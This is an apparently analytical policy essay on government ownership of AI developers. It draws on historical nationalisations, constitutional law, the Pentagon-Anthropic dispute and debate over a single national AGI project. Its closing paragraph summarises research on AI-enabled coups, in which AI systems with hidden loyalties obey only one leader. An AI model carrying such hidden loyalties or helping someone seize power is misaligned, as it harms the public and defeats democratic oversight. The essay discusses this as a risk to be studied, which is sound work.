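A government that pays the market price for its shares doesn't redistribute anything at first, because the price already reflects the profits that investors expect. The public gains only if AI companies do better than investors expected. Suppose the state borrows $500 billion to buy 5 per cent of companies worth $10 trillion, and their value then falls by 60 per cent. The shares are now worth $200 billion, but the state still owes $500 billion. If it had taxed profits instead, it would have lost some revenue but had no debt to repay.

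Schena asks what would happen if AI companies proved unprofitable and their share prices fell. Huddleston and DeHaven warn that the state could also choose the wrong company, citing a 1998 headline that called Yahoo the winner in internet search. Buying a small stake in every developer would largely remove that risk, and buying gradually over ten years would reduce the risk of paying the peak price. Neither would help much if investors stayed too optimistic about the whole industry for a decade.

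The better argument for the state buying AI shares at a fair price is that they would act as insurance. The shares should pay best in a future where AI does most of the work, when wages and the taxes on them might fall. A worker could reasonably want some of these shares even if they were no bargain, and most workers own few. But the insurance has to reach the people who lose out. Schena points out that income from the federal government's current shareholdings returns to the government with no set purpose, and that no programme directs it to workers displaced by AI.

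### Which arguments apply to which industry

The case for state ownership is strongest for networks, and for services in which the state has power over people who can't go elsewhere. It is weakest for frontier AI development, where a monopoly looks unlikely to last and choosing the wrong research would be very expensive. In the table, the second and third columns give reasons for state ownership, and the fourth gives a reason against it. The last column shows where there may be large profits to share, though a tax could often share them as well.

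| Industry | Natural monopoly | Quality that contracts miss | Need for many competing experiments | Large profits to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grids and water pipes | Strong | Moderate, because owners can postpone maintenance | Weak | Only if regulation fails |
| Prisons and policing | Weak | Strong | Weak | No |
| Benefit decisions made by AI | Weak | Strong | Moderate | No |
| AI data centres | Moderate, with few owners | Weak, because computing time is easy to measure | Moderate | Possibly |
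| Advanced chips | Moderate, with very large fixed costs | Weak | Strong | Yes, while few firms can make them |
| Frontier AI models | Weak on the evidence of 2026 | Strong for safety, weaker for everyday use | Very strong | Only if the leaders keep their lead |
| Firms that use AI, such as accountants | None | Weak for most services | Strong | Rarely, once rivals adopt it too |

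## What past nationalisations achieved and cost

If the economic arguments are right, state ownership should work best for networks and worst where success depends on trying many new ideas. Past takeovers are the main evidence on this. The reason for a takeover matters as much as the industry, because a government that wants to win a war runs a company differently from one that wants to save jobs or collect oil revenue.

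### American railways and telephones in the First World War

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, hundreds of companies ran its railways. They tried to coordinate voluntarily, but in early November more than 180,000 loaded freight cars were stuck at East Coast ports, and shippers were short of 148,000 cars, according to Financial History (2024). President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on 26 December. They made up about a twelfth of the American economy, Hanna notes in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*.

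The railway companies kept legal ownership. The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress (1918)) offered each of them compensation of up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government put experienced railway managers in charge, pooled the freight cars, ignored shippers' preferred routes and stopped anyone from loading a train until they could show that it would be unloaded promptly. Financial History reports that the shortage of cars had become a mild surplus within a year.

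The head of the railway administration later told President Coolidge that expenses had exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over 26 months, according to Time. Guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after their return cost another $536 million. Claussen's *Railroad Administration, U.S.* describes $1.12 billion as mostly spending on improvements and equipment, but it is counted as a loss in the official tally. Wages rose, and *The Railroads under Government Operation* (Cunningham, 1921) records that the administration finally refused to raise its rates any further, so part of the deficit was a subsidy to the railways' customers and workers.

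Railway unions wanted the state to buy the companies and run them through a board of workers, officials and members of the public. Congress rejected the plan, and the owners got their railways back on 1 March 1920.

The US government controlled the telephone system for only a year, from 31 July 1918. It cited spies and a threatened telegraph strike as reasons for the takeover, although the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, had wanted public ownership for years. He kept the existing managers and guaranteed the $8 dividend on each share of AT&T, the dominant company. He raised long-distance charges by 20 per cent and introduced installation fees of $5 to $15. The system still ran a deficit, and the Treasury paid just over $13 million to cover it. Burleson also resisted wage demands, and telephone workers in New England went on strike. By June 1919 the companies, the unions and the state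 regulators all wanted government control to end.

Janson and Yoo (2013) conclude in *The Wires Go to War* that governments struggle to oversee fast-changing, capital-intensive industries. One year of wartime inflation is weak evidence for this, since copper had doubled in price and AT&T's wage bill had risen sharply. The effect on competition is clearer. Burleson approved 34 mergers between competing telephone companies, so the industry was more concentrated when the government returned it than when it took control.

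Hanna describes how the Navy took control of radio, a younger technology. It took over about 50 commercial stations, closed the rest, bought two major companies' patents and equipment, and overrode patents to encourage innovation. After the war, it refused to return the industry to its former owners because they had foreign connections, and passed it to a new American company, RCA. The Navy's temporary control therefore determined who owned the industry for years afterwards.

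The railway terms would suit AI badly. A developer that had made losses for three years would receive nothing under the basic formula, though the 1918 law let the president agree a different sum where recent investment had yet to raise income. The law also promised to return each railway in substantially as good repair as before. Ordinary maintenance can preserve track for 26 months, but AI of a given quality gets cheaper so quickly that a developer given back the same models and chips after two years would have lost most of its business. A government that took temporary control would have to keep investing at the same pace as the leading AI developers.

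### British coal, railways and steel

Britain's Labour government took over the coal mines in 1947 and the railways in 1948. Miners had demanded public ownership for decades. The war had left the railways in poor condition, and the rail companies could not afford the repairs, according to The Conversation's *Britain's railways were nationalised 70 years ago*. *The Political Economy of Nationalisation in Britain, 1920–1950* (Millward and Singleton, 1995) explains that many moderate groups also came to expect economic benefits from public ownership.

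Former owners received government stock, a form of bond. Hansard (1970), the record of Parliament, lists the amounts.

| Industry | Date | Stock issued for compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1946 | £242 million |
| Electricity | 1947 | £341 million |
| Gas | 1948 | £189 million |
| Transport | 1948–1962 | £1,074 million |
| Steel | 1967 | £678 million |

Tax Research UK's *Labour's nationalisations in the 1940s increased the national debt by 25%* (2022) measures the increase as a share of GDP. Its 25 per cent figure looks high beside Hansard's list, whose first four items total about 16 per cent of GDP in 1948, although the list leaves out some smaller takeovers. Both figures overstate the net cost, because the state also gained the mines, railways and power stations. It lost money only if they earned less than the interest on the bonds.

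For coal, that interest was small. At 3 per cent, £242 million of stock cost about £7 million a year, or £10 for each of the 736,000 people who worked in coal mining in 1950. Each earned several hundred pounds a year, so the mines' finances depended far more on wages and output per miner than on what the state had paid. By contrast, if the state borrowed $1 trillion at 4 per cent to buy a leading AI developer with 10,000 staff, the interest would be $4 million a year per employee. The purchase price would then matter far more than any saving from better management.

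Productivity in Britain's nationalised industries grew faster than their reputation suggests. Commercial Motor's *A boost for state ownership* reports the economist Richard Pryke's calculations that, from 1958 to 1968, output per hour worked rose by 114 per cent in electricity and the state airlines, 71 per cent in gas, 57 per cent in coal and 52 per cent on the railways. Iordanoglou, in *Public Enterprise Revisited*, studied a longer period and concluded that public ownership may have had a positive long-term effect. Millward's (2002) review called the book an "extremely thorough demolition" of the belief that these industries were especially inefficient. From 1954 to 1979 their productivity record was better than those of British manufacturing and similar industries in the United States.

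These figures need caution because they measure output per worker, which rises when an industry buys more machinery or closes its worst sites, whoever owns it. If half of all miners work in pits that produce one tonne per miner each shift and the other half in pits that produce two, closing the poorer pits raises the average from 1.5 tonnes to 2 without any miner working better. The coal board closed hundreds of pits in these years, and the railways replaced steam engines with diesels. Pryke himself judged the nationalised industries much more harshly in a 1981 book on the years after 1968. Times Higher Education's *All for a good lost clause* adds that telecommunications did poorly under the Post Office. The evidence refutes the claim that nationalisation ruined productivity everywhere, but it doesn't show that private owners would have done worse.

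Steel had the least stable history. Labour nationalised it in 1951, the Conservatives began selling it in 1953, Labour nationalised it again in 1967 and the Conservatives sold it again in 1988. By 1975 the government had moved £350 million of British Steel's debt into its reserves, according to Hansard (1975), and the company lost about £1.8 billion in the year to March 1980. In 2025 ministers took emergency control of the Scunthorpe steelworks, a step that the Institute for Government's *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?* distinguishes from full nationalisation. A steelworks takes decades to repay its cost, so an owner who expects to lose it after the next election has little reason to invest.

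Governments also used these industries to manage the economy. In 1966 ministers froze public-sector wages after a run on the pound. *Power Failure* (Woodhouse, 2026) describes this as one of many moments that raised the question of whether nationalised industries were independent businesses or tools of policy. Most miners had to accept a pay freeze because there were few other employers nearby, but an AI researcher could take a better-paid job the next week, perhaps in another country.

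### France's reversal after 1982

France had already nationalised electricity, gas, coal and its largest banks between 1944 and 1946. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* describes an electricity industry that, before nationalisation, had roughly 200 generating companies, 100 transmission firms and 1,150 distributors. In Lyon, two rivals sold different kinds of current. The state merged most of these companies into Électricité de France. It sold some of its shares in 2005, bought them back in 2023 and now owns the company outright.

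The takeovers of 1982 were much broader. President François Mitterrand's Socialist government nationalised five large industrial groups, 39 banks and two finance companies to direct investment, modernise industry and protect jobs. The Constitutional Council rejected the first compensation formula as too low, and the final bill came to about 40 billion francs, mostly in bonds. The government then put new capital into the industrial groups and moved businesses between them. Most of these groups were profitable again by the middle of the decade, but it is hard to say how much state ownership contributed, since they had received public money and the world economy had recovered.

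The French right won the 1986 election and passed a law to sell 65 companies. The glassmaker Saint-Gobain was privately owned again less than five years after the state bought it. The stock market crash of October 1987 halted the sales, and a later government resumed them in 1993.

The two French episodes fit the theory quite well. Merging rival power networks brought a lasting saving that most later governments kept. Nationalising chemicals, glass and electronics brought no such saving, so little prevented a sale when voters changed the government. A state that took over AI developers mainly for political reasons should expect the same risk of reversal. A five-year interruption would matter more for an AI developer than for a glassmaker, because it would span many generations of models.

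### Conrail and General Motors

According to Washington Monthly, three ailing companies merged in 1968 to form the Penn Central railway, which went bankrupt in 1970. Much of the industry in the north-eastern United States depended on its tracks. Congress created a company called Conrail, which took over Penn Central and several other bankrupt lines in 1976.

Conrail lost money at first, and the government put in about $7 billion. A 1980 law then gave all American railways more freedom to set prices and close unprofitable lines. Conrail cut more than half of its workforce and reported profits from 1981 onwards. The government sold it to the public in 1987 and received about $1.9 billion, including cash from the company, recovering a little over a quarter of its money. Two other railways paid about $10 billion for Conrail a decade later. Taxpayers missed most of that rise in value, but the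 region kept its freight service.

The rescue of General Motors was faster. The carmaker entered bankruptcy on 1 June 2009, and a new company with far less debt emerged 40 days later. The US Treasury put in $49.5 billion and received 61 per cent of the new company. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, having recovered about $39 billion. CBS News' *A History Of Corporate Nationalization* notes that most American nationalisations took place in wartime but that the financial crisis produced several more.

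The loss of just over $10 billion should be compared with what it would have cost to let the company close. If closure had put 200,000 people out of work for two years, and each had cost the government $25,000 a year in benefits and lost tax, the total would have been $10 billion. The real number is uncertain, because other carmakers would have hired some of the workers but might also have lost suppliers.

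Penn Central and General Motors both owned assets that were still useful once their debts had gone. A failed AI developer would have data centres to sell, but its best model might be out of date within months. Penn Central waited almost six years for its rescue, and an AI laboratory left waiting that long would probably lose its researchers long before the government had finished negotiating. The General Motors timetable is more realistic, but it worked because the company and its main creditors had agreed much of the plan in advance.

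### Oil in Norway, Alaska and Venezuela

Norway founded a state oil company, Statoil, in 1972, soon after the discovery of oil in the North Sea. It gave Statoil large stakes in new fields but let foreign companies work there too, which brought in skills that Norway lacked. One body set policy, another regulated the industry and Statoil acted as a business. Norway began selling shares in Statoil, now called Equinor, in 2001 and still owns about two-thirds of it.

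The oil fund is a separate institution that parliament created in 1990. It is now worth more than $2 trillion (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*), which is more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The fund invests abroad, and governments aim to spend no more than its expected real return, currently about 3 per cent a year. Most of the state's oil income comes from a 78 per cent tax on profits and from direct shares in the fields, and much less comes from the company's dividends. Norway's wealth is therefore weaker evidence for owning an oil company than for taxing the industry heavily and saving the money.

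Alaska built its fund without a state oil company. The fund has collected surplus oil revenue since 1976 and, Schena reports, now holds $91 billion, roughly $120,000 per resident. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, about 1 per cent of that per-resident amount. The fund also supports the state budget, so paying residents more leaves less for schools and roads. An AI fund that started with generous dividends could face the same trade-off once tax revenue fell.

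Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, shows how badly nationalisation can go. The government nationalised the oil industry in 1976, paid the foreign companies about $1 billion and for two decades left professional managers largely in charge. After a strike against President Hugo Chávez in 2002 and 2003, the government dismissed about 18,000 employees, nearly half the workforce. It also spent oil income on social programmes while the company neglected its wells. Output fell from more than 3 million barrels a day in the late 1990s to well under half that by the end of 2018. American sanctions contributed, particularly the near-total ban on trade with the company in January 2019, but most of the decline came before that ban.

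PDVSA is the most useful warning for AI among the oil cases because it lost its experts, many of whom found work in Colombia, Canada and elsewhere. Venezuela still had its oil in the ground and could hope to rehire people later. A state AI laboratory that lost half its researchers would have no comparable asset to fall back on, and its rivals would have gained those researchers.

### Airbus and other technology companies

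Several European governments backed Airbus from about 1970 because no private European company could challenge the American aircraft makers. Airbus succeeded in challenging them, and it delivered more airliners than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025.

R Street, a think tank that opposes government stakes in AI, accepts that Airbus challenged Boeing but blames Airbus's state owners for the A380 crisis of 2006. The airliner fell more than two years behind schedule, initially costing the parent company $7 billion. The French president and German chancellor then negotiated over which country's factories would lose jobs, and the chief executive called political interference "a poison".

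State money got Airbus through decades of development that private investors might not have funded, but politics made its factories more expensive to run. Other causes of its success included Boeing's problems with the 737 MAX and a 2013 reform that reduced the French and German governments' power over the company. Supporters of nationalisation should also count the cost of the subsidies. The World Trade Organization ruled some of them illegal, along with some of the American aid to Boeing.

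An Airbus programme could run years late and still pay for itself because an aircraft design can sell for decades. The A320 first flew in 1987, and updated versions are still selling. An AI model, by contrast, is worth very little if it is two years late.

R Street argues that government ownership of this kind reliably leads to stagnation and decline, but it describes the results at Airbus as mixed. It also blames Germany's slow broadband on the government's remaining stake in Deutsche Telekom. That explanation is doubtful, because Britain was also slow to install fibre even though its main telephone company was fully private. R Street's Renault example is stronger. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker from 15 to almost 20 per cent, and it kept the extra shares only long enough to defeat a resolution that would have denied it double voting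 rights. A government with 5 per cent of an AI company could do something similar if shares were for sale.

Rolls-Royce is a more hopeful example. The British government bought its aero-engine business in 1971, after the cost of developing a new engine had bankrupted the company, and sold it in 1987. That engine became the basis of a very successful family of engines. But the company could keep its expertise through the crisis because British engineers had few other places to design large jet engines.

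### What happens when states sell companies

Individual cases can support almost any conclusion, so economists have also compared large numbers of firms before and after privatisation. The best-known survey, Megginson and Netter's *From State to Market* (2001), found that privatisation "works" in most settings, meaning that firms become more efficient and more profitable. An earlier version went further and called the evidence that private firms outperform state-owned ones "conclusive". *Size and Impact of Privatisation* (Megginson, Netter and Chahyadi, 2005) was still favourable to privatisation.

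A rise in profit doesn't show that society gained, because the money could have come from customers or workers. In a 1999 paper, *The Benefits of Privatization*, Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes estimated where the gains came from at all 218 non-financial companies that Mexico privatised between 1983 and 1991. On average, operating profit rose by 24 percentage points as a share of sales, which closed the gap with private firms in the same industries.

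| Source of the gain | Share of the gain | Percentage points of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices, paid by customers | 10% | 2.4 |
| Savings from laid-off workers | 33% | 7.9 |
| Higher productivity | 57% | 13.7 |

More than two-fifths of the extra profit was therefore a transfer from other people. The firms cut roughly half their jobs, though the workers who stayed earned more. Taxes took slightly more than half of the increase in operating income, so the public recovered part of it. The productivity gain is still large, but Mexico was opening its economy to trade and deregulating industries at the same time. Firms in deregulated industries caught up faster, which suggests that competition explains some of the improvement.

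Other studies find smaller effects or none. Foreman-Peck (1989), in *Competition, Ownership and Productivity Growth*, used two methods to compare British Telecom's performance after its 1984 privatisation with the performance expected under its earlier organisation. Both showed little difference in efficiency. Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues reviewed the former communist economies, where fifteen years of experience allowed a more rigorous analysis of cause and effect. Privatisation mostly improved performance in Central Europe, especially when foreign companies bought the firms. In Russia and neighbouring countries, sales to domestic owners often made no measurable difference or did harm. The new owner's skills, money and competitors seem to matter at least as much as private ownership itself.

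### How the choice of firms distorts the evidence

Governments tend to take over firms that are failing and sell those that investors want. Suppose ownership has no effect on performance, and a country has 100 steelmakers, of which 90 produce 100 tonnes per worker and ten produce 70. If the government takes over those ten, state-owned firms will be 30 per cent less productive than private ones, even though ownership did not cause the difference.

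Demand then picks up, and five of the ten recover to 100 tonnes. The government sells those five and keeps the rest. The privatised firms now look 43 per cent more productive than the state-owned ones. A study that followed the five from the year of their rescue to some years after their sale would also find a 43 per cent gain, although private ownership caused none of it.

Governments can add to this illusion by preparing a company for sale. Conrail made its deepest cuts and returned to profit under state ownership, and British Steel shed most of its workforce before the government sold it. A study that treats the years just before a sale as normal state management may understate what the new owners achieved, while one that starts in the worst years may credit them with changes that officials made. Writing off a company's debts before a sale also raises its later profits without making it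 more efficient.

The Mexican study partly addresses the problem by comparing each company with private firms in its industry and by including every sale of a non-financial company. No statistical method can fully remove the problem, because the same events often cause both the change of owner and the change in performance.

Clifford Chance's *UK Nationalisation* lists British takeovers from Rolls-Royce in 1971 to the banks in 2008 and notes that nationalising businesses that shareholders consider successful would be a departure. Senator Sanders's bill would do that to AI companies. Studies of privatisation mostly describe overstaffed state companies improving under new owners, so it doesn't follow that a lean private company would lose as much if nationalised. The plan to take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if they fail is closer to past nationalisations, so Conrail and General Motors are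 better guides to it.

### How well the cases fit an AI developer

A leading AI developer has thousands of employees, while the British coal industry had hundreds of thousands. The US government's 1918 contract with AT&T allowed 5.72 per cent a year for wear and ageing, which implies that telephone equipment lasted about 17 years. If AI chips last five years, the equivalent allowance is 20 per cent a year. The table gives an assessment of how far each case applies to AI.

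| Case | Workforce | How quickly the assets aged | Whether experts could easily leave | Relevance to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1917–1920 | Very large | Slowly | No | Low for developers, moderate for sharing data centres in an emergency |
| US telephones, 1918–1919 | Large | Slowly | Few rivals to join | Moderate, mainly as a warning about mergers and guaranteed returns |
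| British coal and railways | Very large | Slowly | Rarely | Low |
| France, 1982 | Very large | At moderate speed | Sometimes | Moderate, because it shows the risk of reversal |
| Conrail and General Motors | Large | Slowly | Sometimes | Moderate, and only for a rescue |
| Norway's and Alaska's funds | Very small | Not applicable | Not applicable | High for saving revenue, low for running a company |
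| PDVSA | Moderate | Slowly, if maintained | Yes | High, as a warning about dismissing experts |
| Airbus | Large | Slowly | Sometimes | Moderate, because the product cycle was much longer |

One advantage of nationalising an AI laboratory is that it has a small workforce, so the government would have few jobs of its own to protect. Much of the political trouble in British coal came from pit closures that threatened whole towns. But the government would face pressure over the jobs its models replaced elsewhere, which none of these state companies experienced on a comparable scale.

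The need for capital is a bigger obstacle. The British government sold British Telecom partly because the company needed heavy investment in new exchanges, which counted as public spending, and ministers had promised to cut that. If a state-owned AI developer needed $100 billion a year for chips and buildings to stay near the frontier, it would have to ask each year for more than a fifth of what the US corporate income tax raised in 2025.

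## What state control of AI would mean for law, safety and political power

A government that took over an AI developer would also have to pay for the company itself. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, ignoring any change in value that the takeover plan caused. A forced takeover would therefore cost roughly as much as a voluntary purchase.

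### What a purchase would cost

Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, reports that in June private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Nolan gives no exact figure for Anthropic but describes its planned share listing as potentially worth a trillion dollars. Buyers of whole companies usually pay more than the market price, so the table includes a 30 per cent premium. The table also uses a government borrowing rate of 4 per cent.

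| Company | Value in June 2026 | Price with premium | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $850 billion | $1,105 billion | $44 billion |
| Anthropic (assumed value) | $1,000 billion | $1,300 billion | $52 billion |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $1,750 billion | $2,275 billion | $91 billion |
| Total | $3,600 billion | $4,680 billion | $187 billion |

The total is about nine-tenths of what the federal government collected in 2025. It includes rockets and satellites that the government might not want, and it leaves out Google's AI laboratory, which nobody can buy without splitting it from the rest of the company. The government would also take on any losses. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI projected, in internal documents, total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029, which is about one year's interest on OpenAI's purchase price.

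Only Congress can authorise spending from the Treasury, so no president could make these purchases alone. Even accepting free shares would probably require a law. Parekh argues that Congress would have to choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how it could sell them. The Trump administration has nevertheless acquired dozens of smaller stakes under existing laws, including the Defense Production Act.

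### Seizure by the president

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the president could not do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Truman returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike.

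The standard test comes from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent and weakest when Congress has opposed it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president requisition some kinds of property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A court could treat the lapse as a sign that Congress did not want presidents to seize companies. A new act of Congress, like the one that set the terms for the railways in 1918, would remove this objection and leave only the question of compensation.

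The remaining provisions of the Defense Production Act give the president considerable power. He can make a company fill defence orders before other customers' orders, and President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. The act would probably support an order to supply an existing AI model to the military first. It is much less clear whether the act could make a developer retrain the model or drop its conditions of use. The rules under the act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for a product the supplier doesn't supply. The government could reply that the model is the same product whatever uses the contract allows.

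### Whether a tax paid in shares is a taking

Under Senator Sanders's bill, the government would take half of each company without paying for it, by calling the transfer a tax. The Supreme Court has long held that ordinary taxes are not takings. The bill's supporters can also point out that companies would issue new shares, so no investor would have to give up existing ones.

Opponents would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government to keep prices stable. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds. Like that programme, the Sanders bill demands a particular kind of property instead of money.

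A cash tax could cost the owners just as much, but a transfer of shares would also give the government half the votes, which makes it look more like an acquisition than a tax. Companies could also argue that the bill taxes property. The Constitution requires direct taxes on property to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. To counter this argument, the bill is framed as a tax on an activity, the business of large-scale AI.

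No court has ruled on a tax like this, and either side could win. If the companies won on the takings argument, the government would owe them the market value of the shares, which would cancel the public's gain from the tax. Sanders estimates that value at $7 trillion, about 16 months of federal revenue.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can avoid the cost of ownership by using its power as a customer. The United States tested the limits of that power in 2026.

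The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated surveillance by AI when they wrote existing law.

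On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge, Rita Lin, later said these threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

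Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including non-military work. The contractor ban mattered far more than the lost contract. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue in May was nearly $47 billion, so the agreement made up about 0.2 per cent of it. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business.

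Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's opinion.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A defence procurement law first passed in 2010 | A supply chain security law of 2018 |
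| Who can be a risk | An adversary who may sabotage a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product, whatever their motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor ban | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The courts also disagreed about how much power Anthropic has over a model the military already uses. Judge Lin found no evidence against the company's statement that it cannot see, change or shut down a deployed model. The appeals court's majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use the same version for ever. Both points can be true. A military has good reason to avoid a supplier whose next model might refuse an order, but it could test that model before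 using it, as the Pentagon already did.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering deception and sabotage, not restrictions that a company states openly in its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading would let officials threaten almost any software supplier that sets conditions on how the military uses its products.

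On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

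In the dispute, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and find another supplier, but it had not made the company drop the two restrictions. If the state had owned Anthropic, officials could have ordered it to remove them. Hegseth would call that an improvement, since he objected to a company having a veto over military decisions, but people who fear domestic surveillance would see it as the loss of a safeguard.

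### Model review before release

The government also gained influence over which models developers release. The consultancy EY reports that on 5 May 2026 the government announced that several leading developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examine models before release. An executive order of 2 June went further by setting up a framework for officials to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out a mandatory licensing system.

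Developers may still feel they have little choice. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models under government pressure. A company that wants federal contracts, and has seen what happened to Anthropic, has a strong reason to cooperate. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

A month of review is a modest burden if every developer accepts it. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can do grows by about a fifth a month, so a developer that waited alone would fall noticeably behind. If all American developers waited, only foreign rivals would gain on them.

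Secrecy is the bigger problem. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders could not check which models it covered or whether officials treated all developers alike. A published rule with the same one-month limit would give the government the same time for testing while leaving much less room for favouritism.

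### The safety case for one project

Some people think review and contracts will not be enough. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from foreign spies, and that none should control it alone. He expected an arrangement closer to defence contracting than to formal nationalisation. By December 2026, with his deadline still ahead, the government was reviewing models and restricting foreign access to them, but the developers were still separate companies competing fiercely.

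Companies that take time to test AI carefully can lose business to faster rivals. The safety argument for a single project is that no domestic rival could profit from such a delay. The project could also pool the country's computing power, extend its lead over China and use some of the extra time for safety work.

A single project might also be easier to protect. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses its model is 41 per cent. A single project with a 30 per cent risk, three times that of any one developer, would still leave the country safer from theft. It could also use the government's security services, although the government could offer these to private developers too.

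Supporters add that a public project would answer to elected politicians, whereas a company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders. Congress could question the project's managers, set its goals and cut its budget, although how much this helps depends on what Congress is allowed to know.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The closest precedent for state control of AI is the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American nuclear programme from the army on 1 January 1947. Congress put five civilians in charge and gave the government a monopoly over bomb material and the plants that made it. Companies and universities ran most of the sites under contract. A national AI project might work the same way, with today's developers as contractors.

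The commission achieved its most important aim, since no private company ever controlled an American nuclear weapon. Its record on secrecy is less encouraging. The 1946 law that created it made nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and largely cut off even Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. The Soviet Union still tested its own bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. The Soviet Union had help from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied on the wartime project while working at Los Alamos. He did so before the commission existed, but his case shows that a government project with strict security can lose its most valuable secrets.

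Civilian nuclear power developed slowly in the United States. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954, and the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The government monopoly was only part of the reason for the delay, as reactors were also new and coal was cheap.

The commission also had to both promote and regulate nuclear technology. During the 1950s it assured people living near the Nevada test site that fallout posed little danger. Congress later compensated many of those who developed cancer. In 1974 it abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body. A state that owned the only AI developer would have the same conflict and would need an independent regulator from the start.

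AI would be harder to monopolise than nuclear material. Making material for a bomb required enormous plants, while a thief can copy a trained model in a few hours. There was also no private nuclear industry to take over in 1946, whereas AI developers already have customers throughout the economy. Anyone can also download models that are a few months behind the best.

### The case against one project

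Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these arguments and finds the overall effect very unclear. It tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Ending the race between companies could intensify the one between countries. Suppose the United States leads China by nine months, and pooling its computing power would extend the lead to fifteen. If China pooled its own resources in response and gained four months, the lead would be eleven. If bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas then slowed the American project by three months, the lead would fall to eight months, one less than at the start. China might also try harder to steal the model. And a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long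 lead.

Competition between companies can also improve safety. Rivals have the expertise to find faults in one another's systems and a motive to publicise them. They may also publish safety research to look more responsible. A single project would lose these critics, and researchers who disagreed with its managers would have no comparable employer in the country. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and that opposition was among the charges against him when the commission reviewed his security clearance in 1954. The commission withdrew the clearance, ending his career as a government adviser, though its majority cited his character and associations rather than his views on the bomb.

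The most serious objection to state control concerns political power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader could seize power without winning anyone's support if AI systems that obeyed only him replaced soldiers and officials. The danger is greater if the systems have hidden loyalties or a few people have exclusive access to the most capable ones. Such a coup differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone deliberately seizing power.

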